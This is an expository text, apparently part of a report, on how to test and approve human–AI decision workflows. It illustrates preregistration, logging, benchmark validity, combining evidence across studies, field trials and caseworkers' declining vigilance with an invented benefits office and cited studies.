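| Running the study | The AI changes partway through. Participants share tips, or the control group secretly uses AI. People's expectations of AI affect how they work. | Fixed model versions, restricted laptops, separate schedules, an amnesty for people who admit breaking the rules |
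| Documentation | Security and commercial secrecy limit what researchers can publish. Results date quickly. | Different levels of access, advisory boards, clear version labels |

A model changing during a study is the only problem that Paskov and colleagues rate as specific to language models. One interviewee's team was still designing its experiment when the model began refusing more requests, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in a trial at once, the comparison between people with and without AI may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. The comparison becomes unreliable if the update reaches only some participants. The proposed remedy is versioned test infrastructure, in which the provider guarantees one labelled version for the whole study. A customer as small as the benefits office would probably have to negotiate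 this before signing the contract.

Shared task libraries would spread the work of writing good cases. Several benefits offices could pool anonymised claims, for instance, although each would have to check the answers against its local rules. The library would need version numbers, because correcting one answer can change an old score.

The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the list is a good guide to the problems that academic and independent teams face. The remedies are mostly suggestions that nobody has compared in practice. The first version, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), appeared in a RAND working paper series and may not have been formally peer reviewed.

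### Who took part

Reports on AI often include a human baseline without describing the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also calls for reporting any differences between the human test and the AI's. If the AI received claim files as clean text while caseworkers working without AI had to read scans, the comparison would partly measure scan quality.

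The office should add the exact instructions and the pay, including any bonuses, because another site can't copy the test without them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also tells researchers to state the criteria for including and excluding people and to define who counts as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed. Suppose 190 caseworkers enrolled in the office's test and 12 of them are missing from the analysis. If those 12 would have wrongly denied 5% of their 480 eligible claims, including them would have raised the overall rate of wrongful denials from 1.5% to 1.7%, and the workflow would have narrowly failed. Readers could see this possibility only if the report gave the number enrolled as well as the number analysed.

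### Preregistration, logs and failed runs

To *preregister* a test, the office deposits a date-stamped protocol, ideally with an outside registry, before it collects any data. The protocol states the pass rule, the exclusions, the treatment of disputed claims and the test's end date. The office may depart from the protocol, for example after a power cut, but it has to report the change and the reason. Preregistration stops the office from raising a ceiling or dropping an awkward group after it has seen the results, but it can't correct a badly chosen set of claims.

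Stenstrom and colleagues' software calculates a *hash* from the tasks, answers, settings and test software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of these. Nobody can add results to a run unless the hash still matches. The office could publish the hash of its secret claims before the test and later prove that it had not swapped any of them. The hash would not show that the claims were well chosen or that staff followed their instructions.

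During the test, the office needs a time-stamped log of every step on each claim:

- the recommendation exactly as it appeared on screen, with its explanation
- each document the caseworker opened, and for how long
- any question to the AI or a supervisor, and the reply
- each edit to the AI's draft
- the final decision, and whether it overrode the recommendation

The final decisions are enough to calculate the rate of wrongful denials, but the rest of the log helps explain it. The office might change the screen if caseworkers accept a wrong denial without opening the payslip that contradicts it, or change the training if they open the payslip but misread it. Edits also show whether people have slipped from writing decisions themselves into signing the AI's drafts. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees valued such logs for later audits of how participants had behaved. However, people may open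 a document without reading it, and they may work differently if they think their manager will use the log to judge them.

The test also needs a rule for technical failures, because dropping them can change whether the workflow passes. Suppose the AI had returned nothing for 140 of the office's 7,120 eligible claims, mostly those with the longest files, and caseworkers deciding these without it had wrongly denied 21. If they had also wrongly denied 103 of the other 6,980, the wrongful denial rate would be 1.5% excluding the failures, which would pass. Including them would raise it to 1.7%, which is too high to pass a test of this size. The failures should be counted, because claimants with long files would meet them in real use too.

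In the IBIB results, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked fifth of eleven systems with 78.65 points, but first with 90.10 when Stenstrom and colleagues counted only its valid responses. Under their protocol, if a request is lost in transmission, the software may resend it up to three times before recording a failure. That failure stays in the main score, and any later success appears separately. The software never retries a complete but wrong answer. The program that selects requests for a retry has no access to scores or correct answers, so it can't single out wrong answers for another try.

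Even so, the log for one system recorded that two resends succeeded but not which tasks they were for. Stenstrom and colleagues calculate that these resends could have changed its score by up to 2.86 points. For the other ten systems, the log didn't count successful resends. The researchers do account for all 17 launches of the test. They published eleven, replaced four with fresh runs and stopped two early. The office should likewise list every attempt, because retests raise the risk of a false admission.

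### What to release and what to keep back

The trial principles recommend that researchers publish de-identified data on each participant, together with the instructions, scoring rules, prompts and versioned code. A team could go further by turning the protocol into software. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes programs that present information, collect responses and determine what happens next. The program is separate from the participants, so a second team could run the same procedure with its own staff. It could also try the program on language models to find unclear instructions before recruiting anyone. For the benefits office, a program could deliver the claims and enforce the ten-minute limit, but somebody would still have to arrange the phone calls and the busy supervisor.

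The claims themselves are harder to release. They contain medical notes and bank statements, and removing names may not hide a claimant with an unusual family or job. Caseworkers can also be recognisable. In a small branch, "19 years of service, part-time" may describe only one person, whose error rate would then be public. Publishing the claims would also make them unusable as a held-out set.

IBIB keeps its tasks and answers secret but publishes the procedure, summary results and seven made-up sample tasks. Stenstrom and colleagues concede that readers can't verify the scores. This is awkward because they work for Iterate.ai, which sells enterprise AI, and they tested other companies' systems, including competitors'. They also withhold the third provider's name because its terms forbid benchmarking, so nobody else can repeat that run. The office's contract with the supplier should include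 the right to publish results.

A held-out set only partly solves leakage, because each use reveals something about it. Stenstrom and colleagues set aside about 30% of their tasks to check later whether the test had become too easy, but then used the whole reserve on the systems in the paper. They found that four of the seven task groups had become too easy for the best systems, and had no unseen tasks left to confirm this. The office could divide its secret claims into batches and use a new batch for each test.

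Controlled access deals with some of the remaining conflict. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw documentation as deciding how much detail to give each audience. The office could publish the protocol, screens, code and summary results, and let approved researchers examine the decision log and the claims already used on a secure computer. An outside body could hold the unused claims so that neither the office nor its supplier could practise on them. People without access would still have to trust those who had it, but they would no longer have to rely on the office alone.

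### A reporting record

The record below is for the invented test at the start of this section, and every entry in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | New housing claims, excluding appeals, suspected fraud and files with foreign-language documents |
| Verdict | Admissible: met all three requirements at the first attempt |
| Plan | Preregistered on 2 March, test from 16 March to 24 April |
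| Model and route | Build of 12 January, direct from the supplier, no switching; engine and hardware unknown |
| Prompt, tools, index | Prompt 7, income calculator 2.1, document index of 1 February; hashes published on 2 March |
| Interface | Build 4.3, recommendation visible when the file opens |
| Staff preparation | Two-page instructions, three-hour course, at least four weeks' use of the AI |
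| Working conditions | Ten minutes per claim, queue of forty, a phone call about every half hour |
| Escalation | To a supervisor if the caseworker can't confirm the claimant's income; median wait 50 minutes |
| Participants | Caseworkers from four branches on normal pay: 230 screened, 190 enrolled, 180 completed, 178 analysed (two had handled some of the claims before) |
| Claims | 8,900 past claims chosen by a written rule, of which 7,120 eligible; one caseworker per claim; no seeded errors |
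| Correct answers | Three adjudicators per claim, without sight of the AI's recommendation or the original decision; disputed claims reported as a separate scenario |
| Wrongful denials | 105 of 7,120 (1.5%), upper bound 1.8%, ceiling 2% |
| By group | Regular incomes 68 of 6,750 (1%), irregular incomes 37 of 370 (10%) |
| Catch rate | 285 of 356 wrong recommendations to deny (80%), lower bound 76%, floor 70% |
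| Evidence | 1,742 of 1,805 denials (96.5%), lower bound 95.7%, floor 95% |
| Failed requests | 31, all successful on the first resend |
| Departures from plan | One session moved by a day after a power cut, before any caseworker had started |
| Interests | The supplier helped to write the course but saw no test claims |
| Access | Protocol, screens, code and summary results public; log and used claims for approved researchers; unused claims with an outside body |

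## What does a passed test show about readiness for deployment?

If the invented benefits office's workflow passes its test, caseworkers using it should meet the office's three requirements. This conclusion covers only the tested model build, screen and instructions, used under the same working conditions by caseworkers like the 178 who took part, on new housing claims like those in the sample. The office also accepted up to a 5% risk of passing a workflow that falls short.

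A supplier might summarise a passed test in a brochure as "proven safe for benefit decisions", a claim that also covers other offices and newer models that the test didn't include.

### What the score stands for

Benchmarks are often named for something broader than what they measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Just over half of the papers offered any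 evidence that their benchmark was valid.

One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.52). The review also stops at 2024 and covers tests of models, not of workflows. The benefits office's ceiling on wrongful denials is less of a problem, because a wrongful denial is itself the harm the office wants to prevent. Its catch rate is easier to over-interpret, because "effective human oversight" would also include noticing that the AI has started to treat one group of claimants differently, and caseworkers who see one file at a time might never notice that.

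### When evidence settles a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an exact test of whether a benchmark's evidence is enough to decide on deployment. Let E be the evidence that a benchmark records about each candidate, and D the action that is right for that candidate, such as deploying or rejecting it. The evidence settles the decision only if there is a rule φ that turns evidence into the right action every time:

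D = φ∘E

A rule based on the evidence can choose the right action for every candidate if and only if the right action is the same for all candidates with the same evidence. One pair of candidates with the same evidence but different right actions is enough to show that no such rule exists.

Two invented benefits offices make such a pair. They share the earlier override rate of 0.5% and differ only in their catch rates.

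| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate on eligible claims | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Eligible claims wrongly denied | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Right action under a 2% ceiling | Deploy | Reject |

Someone who knows only the model's score has to give both offices the same advice, and it will be wrong for one of them. Further analysis of the score doesn't help, because a confidence interval or leaderboard rank calculated from the same data will also be identical for the two offices. Advising them correctly requires new evidence, in this case the catch rate. Even that may not be enough, because a third office with the same model and a catch rate of 80% would exceed the ceiling if its caseworkers overrode 1.5% of correct recommendations.

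Mansouri and Arai call a group of candidates with the same evidence a *fiber*, and they call it *mixed* if its members need different actions. They measure the share of candidates whose fiber is not mixed. Suppose four of ten offices have a model that errs on 20% of eligible claims, and all four exceed the ceiling. The other six have a model that errs on 5%, and three of them exceed it. The error rate is enough to determine the action only for the first four offices, so the share is 40%. Evaluators can then work out what each additional measurement would cost and how much it would raise this share.

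One of the paper's audits uses Tox21, a public dataset of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. The evidence was each compound's results on seven tests, and the decision depended on an eighth, called SR-p53. The mixed-fiber rate was 97.9%, which is less serious than it sounds because a single compound with a different SR-p53 result makes even a large fiber mixed. When Mansouri and Arai predicted each compound's SR-p53 result from the most common one in its fiber, they were wrong about only 1.19% of the compounds they had held back for checking.

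They also tried a more cautious rule. It decided on a compound without further testing only if at least 50 known compounds shared its seven results and all of them had the same SR-p53 result. It sent every other compound for the SR-p53 test. This cut wrong decisions to 0.027%, but the rule decided only 0.66% of compounds without the test, so most of the gain came from measuring the answer directly. The rule was worthwhile only if a test cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. In JARVIS, a materials dataset where the existing evidence was much less informative, the same approach cut wrong decisions from 20.3% to 0.13%, and the break-even cost of a test was 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision.

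All the paper's data come from chemistry, materials science and computer vision, so its percentages don't apply to human–AI work. The logic still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the candidates are. But an evaluator can rarely run the audit on workflows, because it would require many workflows whose right action is already known. For the benefits office, the test is mainly useful as a question to ask about any score, which is whether two offices could have that score and need different decisions.

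### Supported steps and an unsupported chain

An office without direct evidence may try to build a case from several studies. One might show that the model scores well, another that high-scoring models write good drafts, and a third that reviewers catch most of the remaining mistakes. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that each step in such a chain can have good support while the conclusion has none.

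Two studies can be joined only if the first ends where the second begins. Reynolds compares them on five fields. In the table, a hypothetical supplier's benchmark differs from the benefits office's use on all five.

| Field | Supplier's benchmark | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | Model, screen, instructions and caseworkers |
| Population | Short questions about benefit rules | New housing claims with full files |
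| Conditions | The relevant text is supplied | Ten minutes per claim and a queue of forty |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Eligible claims wrongly denied |
| Period | Last year's build and rules | This year's build and rules |

Both columns are about "benefits work", so people may not notice the mismatches between them. Each mismatch needs its own evidence, such as a study of whether models that answer more questions correctly also make fewer mistakes on full files.

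If all five fields match, Reynolds sets two further conditions. The studies' assumptions have to be compatible, including those about what changes the size of an effect, and the conclusion has to include the uncertainty from each step. Suppose one study puts the AI's error rate between 4% and 6%, and another puts the catch rate between 70% and 90%. The midpoints give a wrongful denial rate of about 1.5%, but the unfavourable ends give about 2.3%, which is above the ceiling. Studies that share test cases or use related models also provide less independent support than the same number of unrelated studies.

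Reynolds gives a legal example for each way that a chain can fail. In the first, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant text. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an AI that searches a legal database. These results don't show how often reviewed memos are defective, because the benchmark doesn't involve any searching and the review study counted only invented citations. Suppose the AI leaves out a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, in 20% of memos. All of those memos could still be wrong after review, even if both results are true. Multiplying the two failure rates would give a defect rate of only 0.1%.

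In a similar real case, suppliers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A firm could repair the chain by having lawyers independently list the controlling cases and then checking every final memo against the list.

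In the second example, the fields do match. Several AI systems handle the same requests, those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects overall. But most defects from the low-scoring systems are invented citations, which lawyers easily notice, while most from the high-scoring systems are omitted cases, which lawyers tend to miss. Reynolds gives no figures for this difference, but the following hypothetical ones fit his description.

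| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defective drafts | 360 | 40 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 342 (95%) | 18 (45%) |
| Defective final memos | 18 (1.8%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| Prediction from the 90% average | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Lawyers catch 360 of the 400 defects, so the 90% average is correct. But the high-scoring system produces slightly more defective memos than the other system, while a firm that relied on the average would expect it to produce a ninth as many.

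In symbols, let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

The review study gives only P(Z | D), the chance of a defective memo given the state of the draft, averaged over all systems. A firm can safely use that average only if the benchmark score adds no information about the final memo once the firm knows the state of the draft. That condition is doubtful whenever a human reviews an AI's work, because better models may well make errors that are harder to notice.

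Reynolds accepts that "defective draft" was too coarse a category and that separating omissions from invented citations would have exposed the mismatch. He recommends separating them. He also concedes that the theory of educational testing already requires support for every assumption in an argument, but he adds a checklist for studies that different organisations carried out separately. Comparing the descriptions of the studies is enough to find the first kind of failure. Finding the second kind takes knowledge of the work itself, so an office shouldn't leave the comparison to clerical staff or software alone.

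### A local study

Reynolds also designs a study that would give a law firm direct evidence, and he describes it as deliberately demanding. In his example, an employment-law group in Ontario wants an AI to draft research memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer reviews every memo line by line before it leaves the firm. The group develops its prompts and scoring rules on old files, then freezes the configuration and tests it on 200 later requests of each kind, taking only one request from each client file.

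Before the AI drafts any memos, two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request and then resolve any disagreements. The AI drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases inserted near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions. Scorers assess every memo before and after review, without knowing which version they are reading. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point, or if the memo omits an authority on the lawyers' list.

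The firm sets its rule before it opens the later files. The evidence supports using the AI if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. It counts against using the AI if the lower bound is above 3% or any final memo contains such a citation. Any other result leaves the question open. Reynolds constructed the results below.

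| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Final citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
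| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The study supports one use, under normal search conditions, and provides no evidence about a later model or an updated database. Pooling the first two rows, which would give three defective memos out of 400 and an upper bound of about 1.9%, would hide the lack of evidence about how the workflow performs when search results are misleading. Reynolds also calculates the bounds as if memos were independent, although each lawyer reviews many. He notes that a real study should allow for this, which would widen the bounds.

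The middle verdict would be useful for the benefits office too. In its basic test of 4,000 independent claims, the workflow passes with up to 65 wrongful denials. With 66 to about 95, it fails, but the data don't show that its true rate of wrongful denials is above 2%. With more than about 95, the data do show this. If the result falls in the middle range, the office may reasonably collect more data under a rule it fixed in advance, but if the result is above that range, the office needs a different workflow.

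### Extending a benchmark or replacing it

If the law firm's study succeeds, it won't confirm the model's high benchmark score for legal reasoning, though the developer may claim that it does. The firm tested only one system, whose score is the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. The local study replaces the benchmark as evidence for the firm's decision, so the firm would have the same reason to use the AI if nobody had published the score.

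To *extend* the benchmark, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests and check whether those with higher scores produced fewer defective final memos. The sample size for this comparison is the number of systems. Three systems tested on 400 requests each provide only three benchmark scores, so treating them as 1,200 data points would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

In a third relation, which Reynolds calls *convergence*, separate studies bear on the same claim but none supplies a premise for another. For example, the office could compare the catch rate in its test with the rate in its ordinary logs. If the two agreed, the office would be more confident, provided the two sources don't share the same mistakes.

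Replacement is usually the better choice for a single decision, because the office can answer its question without first working out what the model's score means. Extension takes more effort, but it could save later users a lot of work. If a benchmark reliably predicted wrongful denials across twenty offices and several models, the next office could use it to choose which model to test.

Developers and users both have to supply evidence of readiness, because only the office can sample its own claims and observe its caseworkers, and only the developer can say exactly which model it tested and how. Reynolds asks developers to keep results for individual test items because averages can hide information needed for the next study. He cites work by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang in which irrelevant text changed models' average scores by a median of only 0.7 percentage points, but changed scores on individual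 items by a median of 6.8 points. An office whose files are full of irrelevant pages would need to know the item-level figure.

### What a test can't show

Some effects appear only when real people use a workflow for real decisions over a long time, partly because serious harms may be rare. If the workflow causes a particular harm in one claim out of 10,000, a test on 7,120 claims has about a 49% chance of missing it. An office that used the workflow to decide 100,000 claims a year would cause that harm about ten times.

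At scale, a single error can also affect many people at once. If the AI misreads a new payslip format from a large employer, hundreds of that employer's staff could lose benefits in the same week, and the supervisors who might have noticed the error would be busy with complaints. Caseworkers working separately without AI would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

Incentives may change after a successful test. Managers who see that caseworkers agree with the AI on most claims may reduce the time per claim from ten minutes to seven. The tested conditions then no longer apply, even if the software hasn't changed. Deployment also affects people outside the workflow. Advice charities may have to help with more appeals, and some eligible people may stop applying because they have heard that a computer decides.

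In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare benchmarks to laboratory results in medicine, local pilots to case reports, and long-term studies across many sites to epidemiology. In their account, these long-term studies can show whether a tool creates extra work for staff, whether people lose skills by over-relying on it, and whether it shifts liability to front-line workers. They cite a workplace study in which employees using generative AI took on more kinds of work and juggled several AI tasks at once, and the AI didn't free up their time.

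Their paper presents plans for FRAME, a forum that would collect such evidence on a large scale, but reports no results from it. The planned tests use remote panels of participants and tasks that stand in for high-stakes risks. These tests would show how much people vary in their use of AI, but panel members have no manager who can shorten the time per claim, so changed incentives would still need study in actual workplaces.

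### Pilots and field studies

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a paper that had not been peer-reviewed, ranks evidence on five levels: laboratory tests; simulations and checks on past cases; independent audits; field trials with monitoring; and certification with continuing review. It would require a field trial followed by certification for serious, hard-to-reverse decisions, and it names welfare eligibility as an example. The benefits office's test used real caseworkers but past claims, so it falls short of a field trial on this scale, however well the office ran it.

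The office could start with a *shadow phase*, in which the AI makes recommendations on live claims but nobody uses them. This would show whether the AI's error rate on new claims matches its error rate in the test, at no risk to claimants. It wouldn't show how caseworkers respond to the recommendations, so the office could then introduce the workflow at one branch for six months, with a rule for when to stop.

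Suppose adjudicators recheck a random 500 eligible claims each month, and the office pauses the pilot if they find 15 or more wrongful denials. If the true rate of wrongful denials is still about 1.5%, the chance of a needless pause in any month is about 1%. If the rate has risen to 3%, the chance of a pause is above 50% each month and about 90% within three months. The sample has to include people who didn't appeal, and the office should correct every wrong decision the adjudicators find. *The Evidence Ladder* also recommends logging overrides, appeals and complaints, and meeting regularly with staff and the people affected.

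Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, has gone through similar stages. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions for errors. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

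Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background and interrupt clinicians only for serious problems. Testing exposed faults that a test of the model alone would have missed. For example, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished writing, causing a series of pointless alerts. Penda then gave the new version to half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. The share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool.

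The study didn't show that reducing errors made patients healthier. With the tool, 3.8% of patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose model the tool used, so a further test was especially valuable.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran that test as a trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians,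 the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

This is the kind of gap Reynolds describes, because the outcome changes from good decisions to patients' health. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, mentions only decisions in its title but clearly reports the result for patients' health too. The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them.

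The trial may also have been too small. Only about 2% of treatments failed, which left little room for improvement. Detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates. So even a large field trial can leave the most important question, whether patients do better, unanswered. This is less of a problem for the benefits office, because a correct decision on an eligible claim already gives the claimant most of what they need.

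### A test result and an approval

An organisation still has to decide whether to use a workflow that has passed. Suppose a workflow wrongly denies 1.5% of eligible claims in tests at two offices. The first office currently wrongly denies 3.5% and the second 0.8%. The first has a good reason to adopt the workflow, but the second would roughly double its wrongful denials, so it would need an unusually strong reason, such as a backlog that leaves claimants without money for months. In Mansouri and Arai's terms, the test result alone can't settle this decision, because the same evidence supports different actions in the two offices.

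Reynolds's law firm has more options to compare than its present practice. It could do without the AI, use it only to suggest searches, let it draft memos with full review, or let it draft with a lighter check. It would have to compare the defects, lawyers' time and risks to client confidentiality under each option. The firm chose how much harm to accept when it set its 3% limit and when it refused to let any other benefit make up for a citation that can't be traced to a source. Evidence can inform these choices, but someone has to make them and be accountable for them.

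Whoever approves deployment also needs the authority to do so. The AI's supplier has no authority over claimants. A testing team can report that a workflow is admissible, but the law may reserve decisions on benefits to certain officials or require the office to consult the public first.

Duke University's health system tested and approved Scout, an AI tool that searches patient records and gives a source for each claim, in separate steps. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in late 2025 in which clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout and their answers were no less accurate, within a margin set in advance. From January to April 2026, Duke's security office examined questions that the trial hadn't covered, such as whether data could leak from one patient's record into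 another's. It found no such leaks, but found that the audit logs needed to be independently verifiable. After the security office, the compliance office and a committee on clinical algorithms approved Scout, Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts in July, on condition that users took a short course.

The separation was incomplete because a limited launch kept expanding during the security review. By July, 867 people had used Scout, though under a research protocol that required their consent. The trial covered seven specialties, but people in more than 20 later used the tool. The accuracy evidence doesn't automatically extend to the untested specialties, and Yeh and colleagues didn't reassess accuracy or study patients' health after the launch. Duke's approval therefore rested partly on a judgement that those specialties were similar enough to the ones tested.

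An authority may also approve a workflow that failed its test. If the alternative is clearly worse, using the workflow temporarily and under close watch could be the best option for claimants. The authority should say openly that the workflow isn't admissible and explain why it is going ahead, instead of raising the ceiling until the workflow passes.

### Would these demands block every deployment?

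One objection is that no office could do all this testing. A test with 178 caseworkers, a pilot and several reviews might take two years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Delay also harms people. If present practice wrongly denies 3.5% of 20,000 eligible claims a year and the new workflow would wrongly deny 1.5%, 400 more eligible claims are wrongly denied for each year of waiting. *The Evidence Ladder* replies that society accepts staged testing for medicines and aircraft, but this comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because people also die when a good medicine is approved slowly.

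The better reply is that the evidence only has to be strong enough to support the claim. Reynolds calls his full design an illustration, not "an entry price". A firm with less money could check a modest number of closed files, run a shadow phase and log incidents. It could then authorize a narrow use on stated conditions and widen that use as evidence accumulated. *The Evidence Ladder* likewise requires only laboratory tests or checks on past data before a company makes product recommendations that people can ignore.

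A small benefits office could, for example, use the AI only for claimants with regular incomes and have caseworkers decide the rest without it. It would have to choose this limit before the test or check it on new claims, because if it ran one broad test and kept only the groups that did well, some of those groups would have passed by luck. Several small offices could also share the cost of a test, as long as they used the same configuration and reported their results separately.

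Penda's experience suggests that gathering evidence in stages is practical in some settings. Penda went from the first version of its tool to the end of a randomised trial in about 17 months, in busy clinics with few resources, and patients received any benefit from the tool for much of that time. The language model cost about four US cents per patient. But Penda had an electronic records system and an established quality team, which many organisations lack.

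The objection is sometimes correct, and the demands do block a deployment. Reynolds accepts that some uses may be impractical if a provider changes its model often and won't let customers freeze a version or find out what changed. The demands would be excessive for a tool that drafts internal emails. But when a workflow helps decide whether people can pay their rent, an office that can't find out how often it wrongly denies claims has no sound basis for approving it.

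## How long does a result remain valid?

Suppose the invented benefits office approves its workflow in May, and in September the supplier offers a new model that wrongly recommends denying 2% of eligible claims, down from 5% with the old one. The earlier test result applies only to the exact configuration tested, but managers may see a new test as a formality because only the model is changing, and it is improving.

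### When a better model gives worse results

As in the earlier example of a model with a 3% error rate, assume that the share of errors that caseworkers catch falls from 80% to 40% because they see fewer of them, and that they still override 0.5% of correct recommendations.

| Share of eligible claims | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrongly recommends denial | 5% | 2% |
| Caseworkers miss the AI's error | 1.000% | 1.200% |
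| Caseworkers override a correct recommendation | 0.475% | 0.490% |
| Wrongful denials | 1.475% | 1.690% |

The office would wrongly deny 338 of its 20,000 eligible claims a year instead of 295, even though its AI makes 60% fewer errors. The workflow would still meet the 2% ceiling, but its catch rate would fall below the 70% floor.

The fall to 40% is only an assumption. With the new model, wrongful denials exceed the old rate only if caseworkers catch fewer than about 51% of errors, and exceed the ceiling only if they catch fewer than about 25%.

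*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, includes a calculation that suggests why people might check less. In its experiment, which involved no people, one language model checked another's financial drafts. Looking up a figure took 3 minutes, and missing an error lost 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error. By that measure, full checking is worthwhile with the office's old model but wasteful with its new one. The AI reviewer did check more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern that the paper's theory predicted. A caseworker probably has even less incentive to check, because the claimant bears most of the harm from a missed error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes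 more accurate.

Experiments with people give mixed results on whether they monitor more reliable systems less closely. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. According to the study's abstract, published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time on them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies that link highly reliable systems to poor monitoring. But in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people rejected wrong advice about equally often whether the automation's reliability was high or low. The flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues likewise found poor monitoring at both high and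 low reliability when the level stayed constant.

A fall in vigilance from 80% to 40% is a pessimistic case, not a forecast. In the visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets that people found fell from 93% to 84% when targets became five times rarer, and the office's errors become only two and a half times rarer.

The catch rate could also fall because the remaining errors are harder to spot. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. In the office's earlier breakdown, misread income figures made up 60% of the AI's errors, and caseworkers caught 90% of them. A new model that never misread a figure would have an error rate of 2%. Caseworkers would then catch 67.5% of its errors instead of 81%, without being any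 less careful. The workflow would no longer meet the floor, even though wrongful denials would fall to about 1.1%.

A forecast that holds people's behaviour constant can't detect either problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food benefits in the United States. When reviewers see only the cases the AI flags and correct 80% of the real errors among them, raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% increases the number of jurisdictions that reach the target from 17 to 21. Raising the reviewers' success rate from 60% to 100%, with the AI's detection rate fixed at 80%, has the same effect. These checks change one rate at a time, so they leave out the case in which a better AI makes reviewers less careful.

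### Trials are slower than models

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of AI assistance in laboratory work from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the top model on its capabilities index kept that position for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the top model would change three or four times between the end of the trial and its publication.

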